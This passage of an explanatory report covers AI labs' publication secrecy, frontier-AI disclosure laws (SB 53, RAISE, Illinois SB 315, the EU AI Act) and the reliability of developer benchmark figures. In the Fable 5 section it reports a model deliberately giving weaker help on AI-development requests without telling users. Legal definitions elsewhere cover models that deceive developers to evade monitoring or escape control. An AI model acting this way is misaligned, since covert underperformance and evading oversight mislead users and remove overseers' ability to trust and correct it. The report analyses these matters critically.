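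The policy also has a tension that has grown since 2023. Anthropic wrote that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, developing compelling evidence of this is essential, and that in the worst case its role would be to "sound the alarm". But convincing evidence that a model is dangerous usually also shows how capable it is. When Anthropic disclosed the large jump in cyber skill of its unreleased Mythos model, it warned defenders but also showed competitors what a model could now do. Its 2023 statement includes reasons to publish such findings and reasons to withhold them, but no rule for deciding between the two.

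### Google DeepMind's embargo

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, meant to protect the company's competitive edge (summarised in The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that management could impose an embargo of up to six months on generative AI papers that DeepMind considered strategic, and that it stopped other papers entirely.

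Google had an obvious commercial reason to become less open. Márquez points out in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* that Google's Transformer became a fundamental part of OpenAI's models. Google was slow to profit from the invention, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. A six-month delay in publishing would give a product team time to use a new technique before competitors could read about it, though it wouldn't have prevented what happened with the Transformer.

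This reason doesn't cover two other claims the scientists made. They said that DeepMind had held back research in which Google's models performed worse than others, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. ITdaily reports that, in the OpenAI case, the company wanted to avoid seeming "hostile".

DeepMind replied that its policy had changed but that it still shared a great deal of research. It said it was updating the policy to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community. That reply is consistent with an embargo. The specific claims about blocked papers still depend on unnamed people, some of whom were unhappy when they left, and outsiders can't tell from the published accounts how many papers DeepMind delayed or why.

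Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, told The Next Web that she found it hard to imagine DeepMind releasing a project like AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and work on it won a share of a Nobel Prize. Her fear may be too broad, because the reported embargo concerned generative AI, where Google competes most directly. But it is partly justified, because DeepMind's teams working on Gemini products now get more resources than its research teams, so less work like AlphaFold may get started.

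### Did the rules drive researchers away?

One unnamed scientist told the Financial Times that being unable to publish is "a career killer" for a researcher, and the restrictions were a direct reason some left. In June 2026, Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the Transformer paper, left DeepMind for OpenAI. Within days, John Jumper, who won the Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) treats both moves as part of an industry-wide competition for staff, intensified by many developers' belief that human-level AI is near.

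*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports the broadest figures, which come from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical workers. Zeki analysed 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 such people for every one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, the ratio was about two to one. In 2022–23 DeepMind accounted for 49% of this hiring in Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but by 2025–26 its share was only 18.6%.

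Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, says the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers think those rules may have made DeepMind less attractive. The timing alone can't show how much the rules contributed, because over the same years Google also merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI group, and moved staff towards Gemini products. Five current and former employees gave Nolan other reasons for the recent departures, including cash-heavy offers from rivals, low morale, frustration with Google's place in the AI race, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. Zeki relies on public information, so it may undercount these workers.

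Where the leavers went is another reason for doubt. Of those who left DeepMind in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI. Anthropic generally doesn't publish capabilities research, yet in 2025 it hired 22 people for every one it lost. Researchers who mainly wanted to publish their methods would have had little reason to choose it. Some may have joined to do safety research, which Anthropic does publish, and others may have objected less to secrecy than to working on Gemini. A comparison between scientists whose papers DeepMind had blocked and similar colleagues whose papers it had approved would be much more informative.

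### Telling the motives apart

For each of the main cases, the table shows whether each of the three motives could explain the company's decision. This is easier to judge than what anyone there was thinking.

| What the company withheld | Preventing harm | Protecting a lead | Avoiding embarrassment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-2's weights, for up to nine months | Yes | Poorly, since OpenAI then gave them away | No |
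| OpenAI: GPT-4's size, data and training method | Yes, while the model was near the frontier | Yes | Perhaps for the data, if its sources were controversial |
| Anthropic: capability methods | Yes | Yes | No |
| DeepMind: strategic papers, for six months | Possibly, though its scientists gave a different reason | Yes | No |
| DeepMind: results unflattering to Gemini | No | Only by protecting sales | Yes |
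| DeepMind: weaknesses in OpenAI's models | Yes, until OpenAI could fix them | No | No |

GPT-2 is the clearest case of a developer withholding something to prevent harm. OpenAI held back the part it thought people could misuse, watched for misuse, and released the model after finding little. If OpenAI had been protecting a valuable asset, it would have had no reason to look for evidence that would let it release the model.

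If the scientists' account is accurate, Google's holding back of unflattering comparisons is the clearest case of avoiding embarrassment. A paper showing that a rival answers questions better than Gemini doesn't help anyone build a weapon or a better model. Google might lose some customers, but it wouldn't give away a technical advantage. Safety could justify delaying a paper only if it described a flaw that attackers could exploit, and then only until Google had fixed it.

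Most withheld training methods fall between these cases. A more efficient way to train models could help a competitor and could also bring dangerous systems sooner, so a company might withhold it for either reason. The company's own explanation doesn't do much to show which reason mattered more, because the safety reason sounds better and is easy to add. Sutskever's remark is useful because he ranked competition, the less flattering reason, above safety.

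A company's later behaviour offers some clues about why it kept a method secret. If it is worried about harm, it should be willing to show the method to a government or a non-competing evaluator, and should worry less once the field has moved on. Disclosing GPT-4's size, for example, can hardly be dangerous in late 2026, when OpenAI's own models are far stronger. Commercial reasons also weaken over time, though a company may keep an old method secret because its newest models still depend on it.

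The same ambiguity arose in June 2026 with Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had built it to recognise requests aimed at developing frontier language models and to give less effective help without telling the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limits visible. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the policy had appeared in the system card, though "tucked away" there, and would have preferred Anthropic to drop the limits entirely.

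The limits fit Anthropic's 2023 wish not to speed up capabilities. They also made one of its best products less useful to people building competing models. Keeping the limits secret made them harder to get around, which would serve either purpose. Because of that secrecy, an outside researcher measuring how well Fable 5 does AI research might have mistaken a deliberate restriction for a lack of skill.

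### The developers that still publish their methods

Several Chinese developers have not become as secretive. DeepSeek and Alibaba release their models' weights, and the 2025 transparency index showed that they disclosed much more about their models' design and origins than Anthropic or OpenAI did.

Developers have commercial reasons to release their models. When other people build products on a developer's models, the developer gains influence and free improvements. GPT-2 is a small example. After OpenAI released the smaller versions, Grammarly used the model to correct grammar, and a programmer built a code-completion tool on it, as Solaiman and colleagues describe. Downloadable weights may matter even more to a Chinese company selling abroad, because customers who wouldn't send their data to China can run the model on their own computers. Those customers also supply the computing power,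 which helps a developer that has trouble buying enough advanced chips.

Publishing probably helps with recruitment too. If DeepMind's scientists are right that secrecy damages a career, a laboratory that publishes detailed papers under its researchers' names can offer them a career benefit that its richer rivals often can't.

A company behind the leaders also has less to lose by publishing. The leaders may already know its best method, and publishing it weakens the advantage of everyone who was keeping it secret. This doesn't explain Meta, which lost half its points in the index in 2025 although its Llama 4 wasn't the strongest model available. The Chinese developers are also selective about what they publish. They share the information that attracts users and researchers, and say less about what their models might do wrong.

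In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, the interviewer raised the possibility that OpenAI's move away from openness had been unnecessary and perhaps even bad for its business, and Altman hinted at open-source models to come. ChatGPT's success makes it hard to argue that secrecy ruined the company. But keeping a model's size or training recipe secret may have protected OpenAI less than its large number of users did, and it could have published more without losing them.

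### Publication policy in 2026

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have issued a new general policy on publishing research in 2026. But Anthropic published its first Risk Report under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, and said it expected to produce one every three to six months. These reports cover more than the system cards and can come out between model releases. Anthropic has thereby committed to regular disclosure about catastrophic risks, but its 2023 position on capability methods hasn't changed.

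OpenAI restated its principles in April 2026 under Altman's name. He listed democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability, and promised that the company would be transparent about when, how and why its operating principles change, but he didn't mention publishing research. OpenAI's later releases, on research speed-up in September and on perplexity in November, were therefore individual decisions, and it has made no general commitment to keep publishing such figures.

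## What does the law require developers to disclose?

Three American states have passed laws since September 2025 that require frontier AI developers to disclose some findings about their models, and the European Union has its own rules. These laws cover a narrow class of findings, mainly about whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, so OpenAI could stop publishing its perplexity figures without breaking any of them. Under the state laws, developers publish summaries when they release a model, and they report findings about models in internal use to a state agency in confidence.

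### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of an online archive of AI legislation, reproduces the full text. The law covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

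A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if the model would contribute materially, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The model would also have to do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyber attack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

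The developer must also publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card with this information meets the requirement. A smaller frontier developer has to give only basic facts, such as the model's languages and intended uses.

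SB 53 would clearly require the invented company Larkspur to disclose only one of the five things it knew about its model, the break-in test, and a summary would be enough. Larkspur could withhold the coding score, the transcripts and the forecast. It could probably withhold the research speed-up too, unless its own framework treated skill at AI research as a step towards losing control of a model.

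A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request because, according to the legislature, they may contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident.

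Developers may redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The description helps readers, but developers can easily avoid giving one. Because the law only requires summaries, they can leave a result out of the summary and have nothing to redact.

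The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. For the smallest company that the law counts as large, one maximum fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027. The frameworks and transparency reports it requires are nearly identical to California's, but New York requires developers to describe their methods "in detail", a phrase that California's law lacks. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' frameworks and reports as identical.

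New York will have more power than California over the information it receives. The New York State Senate's bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires developers to send summaries about internal use to a new office in the Department of Financial Services every quarter, unless the office agrees to another schedule. The office may forward the summaries to other government bodies. California's law explicitly allows this only for reports of incidents and reports from employees. New York's office can also consider new reporting or publication requirements through regulation. It might, for example, require developers to give the number of attempts behind a test score. Fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

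Illinois has gone further by requiring audits. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. The Act takes effect in January 2027, but developers don't have to publish a framework or hire an auditor until a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws amount to a national standard in practice, because developers will offer their models in those states as well as everywhere else.

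Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the audit with earlier laws, which rely on the developer's own documents and statements that it has complied. Under the Senate's version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted documents, but the developer may restrict note-taking and copying. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the state.

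The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law. An auditor could discover that a published summary misstates a test result, but wouldn't have to repeat the test. A developer could therefore pass if it ran the weak biology test it had promised in its framework and reported the result honestly.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act gives regulators more information than California's law does, but it may give the public less. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts California's public reports with the Act, under which companies make the comparable disclosures directly to regulators. The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

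A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Under its safety and security chapter, a company sends the AI Office a detailed report on its model, normally before putting the model on the EU market. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The company has to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it can remove sensitive commercial information. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply to developers whether or not they sign.

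Europeans can still read the reports that developers publish to comply with California law. The extra information that the AI Office receives mostly helps outsiders indirectly, if the Office acts on it.

### A federal bill, an order and an accord

No U.S. federal law yet requires comparable disclosure. The main proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which a bipartisan group of House members introduced on July 23, 2026. According to the lawmakers' summary in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would require model cards, risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, with duties that depend on the developer's size.

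The proposed audits could go deeper than those in Illinois. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, says the government would license competing verification organisations and could revoke the licence of any whose work proved unreliable. Both the verifiers and the developers would have to meet the same standard, adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk. A verifier would therefore have to judge both whether a developer had followed its own plan and whether its precautions were good enough.

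In mid-September the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could be ready for a floor vote in December. Co-sponsor Lori Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the three states' frontier safety laws, so what happens to those laws may depend on what Congress passes.

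President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 lets the government examine the national-security risks of the most advanced models for up to a month before their public release, but developers can refuse (Newsday, 2026). In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined others in urging the White House to publish the framework for these reviews (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Without the framework, outsiders can't tell which findings the government requests.

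The White House Accord on Super Intelligence isn't legally binding either. Trump, who signed it on September 29 with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and appoint a board committee to receive the reports. The accord names no common auditor or test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. None of the four commitments requires a company to publish a result or send one to the government.

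| Instrument | Legally binding? | What the public learns about dangerous capabilities | What an authority or auditor learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | Summaries of tests and results, by release day | Confidential summaries on internal use, about every three months |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | The same | The same, with a power to consider further requirements |
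| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, in stages from January 2027 | The same, plus redacted audit reports from 2028 | The same, plus unredacted documents for the auditor |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The Act binds; signing the Code is voluntary | A summary at most | A detailed report, normally before the model goes on the EU market |
| FRONTIER Act | No, it is a bill | Would get model cards | Licensed verifiers would review the developer |
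| Executive order of June 2026 | No | Nothing | Whatever the developer agrees to show the federal government |
| White House Accord | No | Nothing | The developer's chosen auditor checks its controls |

### A dangerous result in an unreleased model

Suppose Larkspur is large enough for all these laws to apply, and that its next model scores high on a test of whether it can help someone make a biological weapon. Larkspur uses the model only for its own research.

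In California, Larkspur would not have to publish a transparency report on the model. SB 53 requires one only when a developer makes a model available to third parties, and giving an outside evaluator access doesn't count. Larkspur would have to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but the score wouldn't qualify as one. Such an incident involves actual harm, or a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that raises catastrophic risk.

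That leaves the quarterly summary to the Office of Emergency Services. Larkspur would probably have to include the result, but its lawyers might argue otherwise. The duty covers assessments of risk "resulting from internal use", and they could say that the test measures what a stranger might do with the model, not what happens when trusted staff use it for research. A cautious company would reject that argument, since an employee could misuse the model too, but the text isn't explicit.

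If Larkspur said nothing, an employee responsible for assessing such risks could still go to the state's Attorney General or a federal authority. SB 53 forbids the company from retaliating if the employee has reasonable cause to believe its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety.

From 2027, Larkspur would face a similar question in New York, where the office could pass Larkspur's summary to other agencies. Illinois also requires summaries on internal use. These go to the state's emergency management agency, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). From 2028, the Illinois auditor might see the biology result while checking whether Larkspur had followed its framework, but Larkspur could redact the result from the published report.

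In the EU, Larkspur probably wouldn't have to give the AI Office a model report, because these duties apply to models on the European market. That could change if it used the model to run a product it sold there. The executive order would let Larkspur decline a federal review. If Larkspur had signed the Accord, that would involve only its auditor and board. The FRONTIER Act would require nothing unless Congress passed it.

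So a high score on one of the most worrying tests might reach a few state officials as a paragraph in a confidential summary. The federal biosecurity officials best placed to act on the warning might learn of it only if New York's office forwarded it or Larkspur disclosed it voluntarily, as Anthropic did with Mythos's cyber capabilities.

### Would a duty to disclose make companies more open?

Supporters of mandatory disclosure argue, persuasively, that voluntary disclosure puts companies that publish at a competitive disadvantage. A company that publishes a worrying biology result may lose customers and help someone sue it, while a competitor with an equally dangerous model looks safer by keeping quiet. Customers could treat the competitor's silence as a bad sign, but only if they knew it had run the test. When every company must publish, none can gain an advantage by keeping quiet, and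 readers can compare the results. In SB 53, California's legislators made the related finding that voluntary reports from some developers were neither consistent nor sufficient.

The state laws only partly remove the disadvantage of being open, because each developer writes its own framework. A company that tests rigorously for dangerous skills will have more bad results to summarise than one that runs an easy test, so some of the disadvantage now comes from testing rigorously rather than from publishing. Large developers also face fines for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less. A common set of tests would help with both problems, but none of the three state laws prescribes one.

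Critics who object that mandatory disclosure produces documents with little in them can point to the same weakness. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, analyzing a July 2025 draft of SB 53, noted that the bill set no particular standards for developers' safety plans and only required developers to explain whether and how they managed catastrophic risks. The final law also doesn't require developers to report the elicitation or number of attempts behind a result. Larkspur could arguably comply by stating that it tested its model under its framework and found the model below the danger threshold.

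Even such a thin statement has some value, because SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk. The Attorney General could sue Larkspur if its own tests contradicted the statement, though a claim made reasonably and in good faith is exempt. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) makes the more basic objection that SB 53 doesn't provide the experts, plan and legal authority the government would need to respond if these disclosures revealed an imminent catastrophe.

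The limited early evidence on compliance suggests that the law enforces timing better than detail. Anthropic published its card for Claude Opus 5.5 on release day, as SB 53 requires. A delay like Google's in publishing risk results for Gemini 2.5 in 2025 would now violate the law for any model it covers. Detail still varies widely. The GPT-5.5 card, which thezvi found thin, came out months after SB 53 took effect. Comparing each company's cards from before and after January 2026 would better test the law's effect.

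For some time, outsiders will have little to examine about models in internal use. California's emergency office must produce its first annual report by January 2027, but it will cover safety incidents, not the quarterly summaries. New York's first report, due in 2028, may include anything the new office considers relevant to frontier model safety. Illinois's audits will begin the same year.

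## Why do outside researchers measure capabilities instead of relying on the developers' figures?

The state laws let each developer choose its own tests and publish only a summary of the results, so anyone who wants to check a score or compare models from different companies has to run their own tests. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI says that outside testers protect it against blind spots and against its own staff confirming what they already believe.

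### The developer picks the tests and the settings

In December 2024 OpenAI presented o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI said it scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard unpublished mathematics problems. Earlier models had scored below 2% (Fortune, 2025). Epoch AI, the research institute that built the benchmark, later tested the released version of o3 and got about 10% (Gülen, 2025). TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* dates Epoch's result to April 18, 2025.

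Both figures may be right, because the two tests used different versions of o3, different questions and probably different amounts of computing power. Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had optimised the released o3 for speed and everyday use, so it could score differently from the version in the demonstration (quoted by Candid.Technology). Epoch had also updated the problem set by then. Open Philanthropy cautioned that o3's 25% came from OpenAI's own test, with much more computing power than earlier models had used. The two scores alone aren't enough to tell how much each difference mattered.

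A result from a different benchmark supports Zhou's account. ARC Prize found that the released o3 also did much worse than the December version on its reasoning puzzles, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. Training the December model on FrontierMath's answers wouldn't alone explain a drop on unrelated puzzles. The 25% score was therefore useful for tracking the frontier, because it showed what OpenAI could achieve with its strongest version, but it was a poor guide to the product that people later used.

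Readers in December also knew too little about OpenAI's relationship with the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned. It had access to the questions and solutions, except that Epoch would withhold the solutions to a set of 50 problems still being prepared. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known the details. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the material, according to The Decoder.

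Nobody has published evidence that OpenAI broke that agreement, but in December an outsider had no way to check. The 50 withheld problems allow a rough check. If a model does about as well on them as on the others, it probably didn't learn the solutions in training. With only 50 problems, though, a model that would score 25% on a very large set of similar problems could score anywhere from about 13% to 37% by luck. The comparison could show that a model had memorised most of the answers, but it probably wouldn't detect a modest advantage.

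A developer's figures can also change within hours. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the post that launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and found that OpenAI had changed five metrics. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, the score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI also raised the score of its older model, Sol, on a cyber test from 5.5% to 11.5%. It then considered reversing the change because the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy.

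OpenAI told Forlini that most scores vary by a few points with the checkpoint, the harness and the run, and that the changes reflected its best estimate of what the available models can do. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised, since these settings are often still changing in the last days before a launch. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", in which a company maximises its scores by rerunning tests under different conditions. The changes don't show which explanation is right, since some of them made Astra look worse by comparison, including higher scores for two Anthropic models on a healthcare test.

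The way OpenAI reports scores can bias them upward, whatever anyone's motives. According to its footnotes, each score is the maximum at any effort, meaning the best result from any of the model's reasoning levels. Suppose a model is equally good at six levels, and each result has a random error with a standard deviation of two points. The best of the six results will be about 2.5 points too high on average. An outside tester can avoid this by fixing the settings in advance or by publishing every result.

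### Why the companies' scores don't line up

ARC Prize published every result when it tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. OpenAI had put 99.9% in the introduction to its launch post. The table gives the scores at every level of reasoning effort. The Provider Adapter runs also cost less at each level, about $17,000 to $23,000, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 in the Standard harness.

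| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Astra scored 34 points higher with OpenAI's memory features and no reasoning than it did in the Standard harness at maximum effort. How much reasoning helps also depends on the harness. The gap between the best and worst effort levels is 45 points in one and 3 in the other. In the Standard harness, Astra scored higher with no reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model that can't reason privately writes more of its thinking into the visible notes, which the Standard harness keeps.

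The 99.9% therefore doesn't measure Astra's lead over another company's model unless someone gives that model similar help. Nvidia has tried this with Claude Opus 5. According to TNW, Nvidia's harness took the model from scoring 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level.

Launch posts often hide such differences. Forlini notes that OpenAI usually takes the scores for other companies' models from published leaderboards instead of running the tests itself. Neighbouring columns in a table can therefore reflect different harnesses and amounts of computing power. Organisations that run every model themselves can avoid this. One of them, Artificial Analysis, gave Astra 61 on its general index, the same as its predecessor and five points behind Fable 5.1, according to TNW. That result was much less impressive than the ones OpenAI had chosen for its launch, although the ranking is now out of date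 because Artificial Analysis rebuilt the index with harder tasks the next day.

OpenAI reasonably objects to testing all models under the same conditions, because discarding private reasoning handicaps models trained to keep it. There may be no harness that is fair to every model, but an outside tester can choose one, describe it and use it for every model. Readers still have to check which questions the tester used, since Sol scored 7.8% on ARC Prize's semi-private games and 13.3% on the public ones with the same official harness.

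The scoring rule matters too. A person can solve every game in ARC-AGI-3, but the score depends on how few actions a player takes, so a player who takes too many doesn't get full marks. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored only 48% on the public set.

### Broken questions and leaked answers

Sometimes the test itself is flawed, even when the settings are fine. OpenAI has done some of the most thorough work on this problem, which shows that developers also correct the record. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) audits a benchmark that the company had helped create. In 2024 software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an older benchmark, and OpenAI kept 500 for SWE-bench Verified. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test caused the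 remaining failures.

Each problem in SWE-bench Verified comes from a real bug in public software. The model receives the bug report and the code from before the repair, and writes a fix. Hidden tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI took the 138 problems that o3 hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers examine each one. It concluded that 59.4% had serious flaws. In one problem, the hidden tests require a function named `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentions, so a model that repairs the bug correctly but gives its function another name fails. In another, the tests cover three bugs, although the description covers only one.

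About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%, so the best models were already close to the highest legitimate score.

Some models had got past the flaws by recalling memorized answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a setting, `edit_only`, that the problem description didn't ask for. In its private reasoning, the model recalled the setting from the software's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. All three could reproduce some of the original repairs or details of the problem descriptions from memory. A higher score could therefore mean that a model had seen more of the answers, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

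OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, in its place, then audited that one too. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that one review, using AI agents and a researcher's judgement, found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by software engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

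If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so loose that an incomplete fix passes. In other cases the model may have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement, although OpenAI found much less evidence of leaked answers in this benchmark than in SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI's staff could read GPT-5.2's private reasoning, which most outsiders can't, so the company was well placed to find the leak. It also publicly admitted that its own recommendation had been a mistake. But by the time of the first audit, developers had been using SWE-bench Verified in their launches for about a year and a half, and OpenAI had used this kind of test to track progress for its safety framework.

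Outside researchers make the same mistakes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that in June 2026 Epoch corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed 12 more, a total of 147 of the original 350 (42%). Both o3 scores predate the correction. Epoch keeps a list of the changes and a copy of the old version, so readers can at least tell which scores to distrust.

### Questions that a seller has little reason to ask

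Outsiders don't see every test a company runs, so they can't be sure which questions its staff have ignored. But a company has little to gain from publishing some results, such as the point at which its product stops being worth the money.

METR's "expenditure horizon" for AI research is the budget at which an AI agent and a human researcher achieve the same improvement for the same cost. The agent is better value on smaller budgets, and the person is on larger ones. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, which used a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimated that a further 1% improvement took a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

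METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each per run to improve on a recent record. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. METR considers the cost of the human work very uncertain because it is based on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimate. The dollar figures could easily be wrong by a large factor, but unlike a benchmark score, they let a buyer compare a model with the cost of hiring someone.

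In November 2026 METR also published results on work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new tests of AI capabilities, and that its researchers considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Developers have made most progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer and so train the model automatically. Benchmarks mostly use the same kinds of task because they are easy to score, so they tend to miss the areas where models are weakest.

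OpenAI had been looking at something similar and reported the same kind of gap in its own data that week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). So a developer may also investigate an awkward question and even publish the answer, but outsiders can't count on it.

### How METR's time horizon works

The best-known outside measure is METR's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when a model can complete it at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR designed it because models soon saturate ordinary benchmarks, and researchers can't join the scores from an old benchmark to those from its harder replacement to draw a trend. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that no existing test was both easy enough for the 2019 model GPT-2 and hard enough for a model from 2025. METR therefore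 combined tasks from three benchmarks and put them on a common scale.

The scale is the time a skilled person needs for a task. The original set had 66 tasks that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds. Its longest tasks included research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. One programming task, matching payments across time zones and currencies, took experts nearly 24 hours on average, according to Marcus in *The latest AI scaling graph*.

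METR then has a model attempt the tasks and records how often it succeeds at each. Success rates generally fall as the human time rises. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near 100% for very short tasks to near 0% for very long ones. In one common form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (log₂ H − log₂ t)))

H is the 50% time horizon, because when t equals H, the part in brackets is zero and P is one half. The slope, k, sets how quickly success falls each time the task doubles in length. METR chooses the H and k that best match the model's record.

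A model with a horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling has about a 77% chance of succeeding at a 1-hour task. The task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the exponent is −1.2 and the chance of success is 1 / (1 + 0.30).

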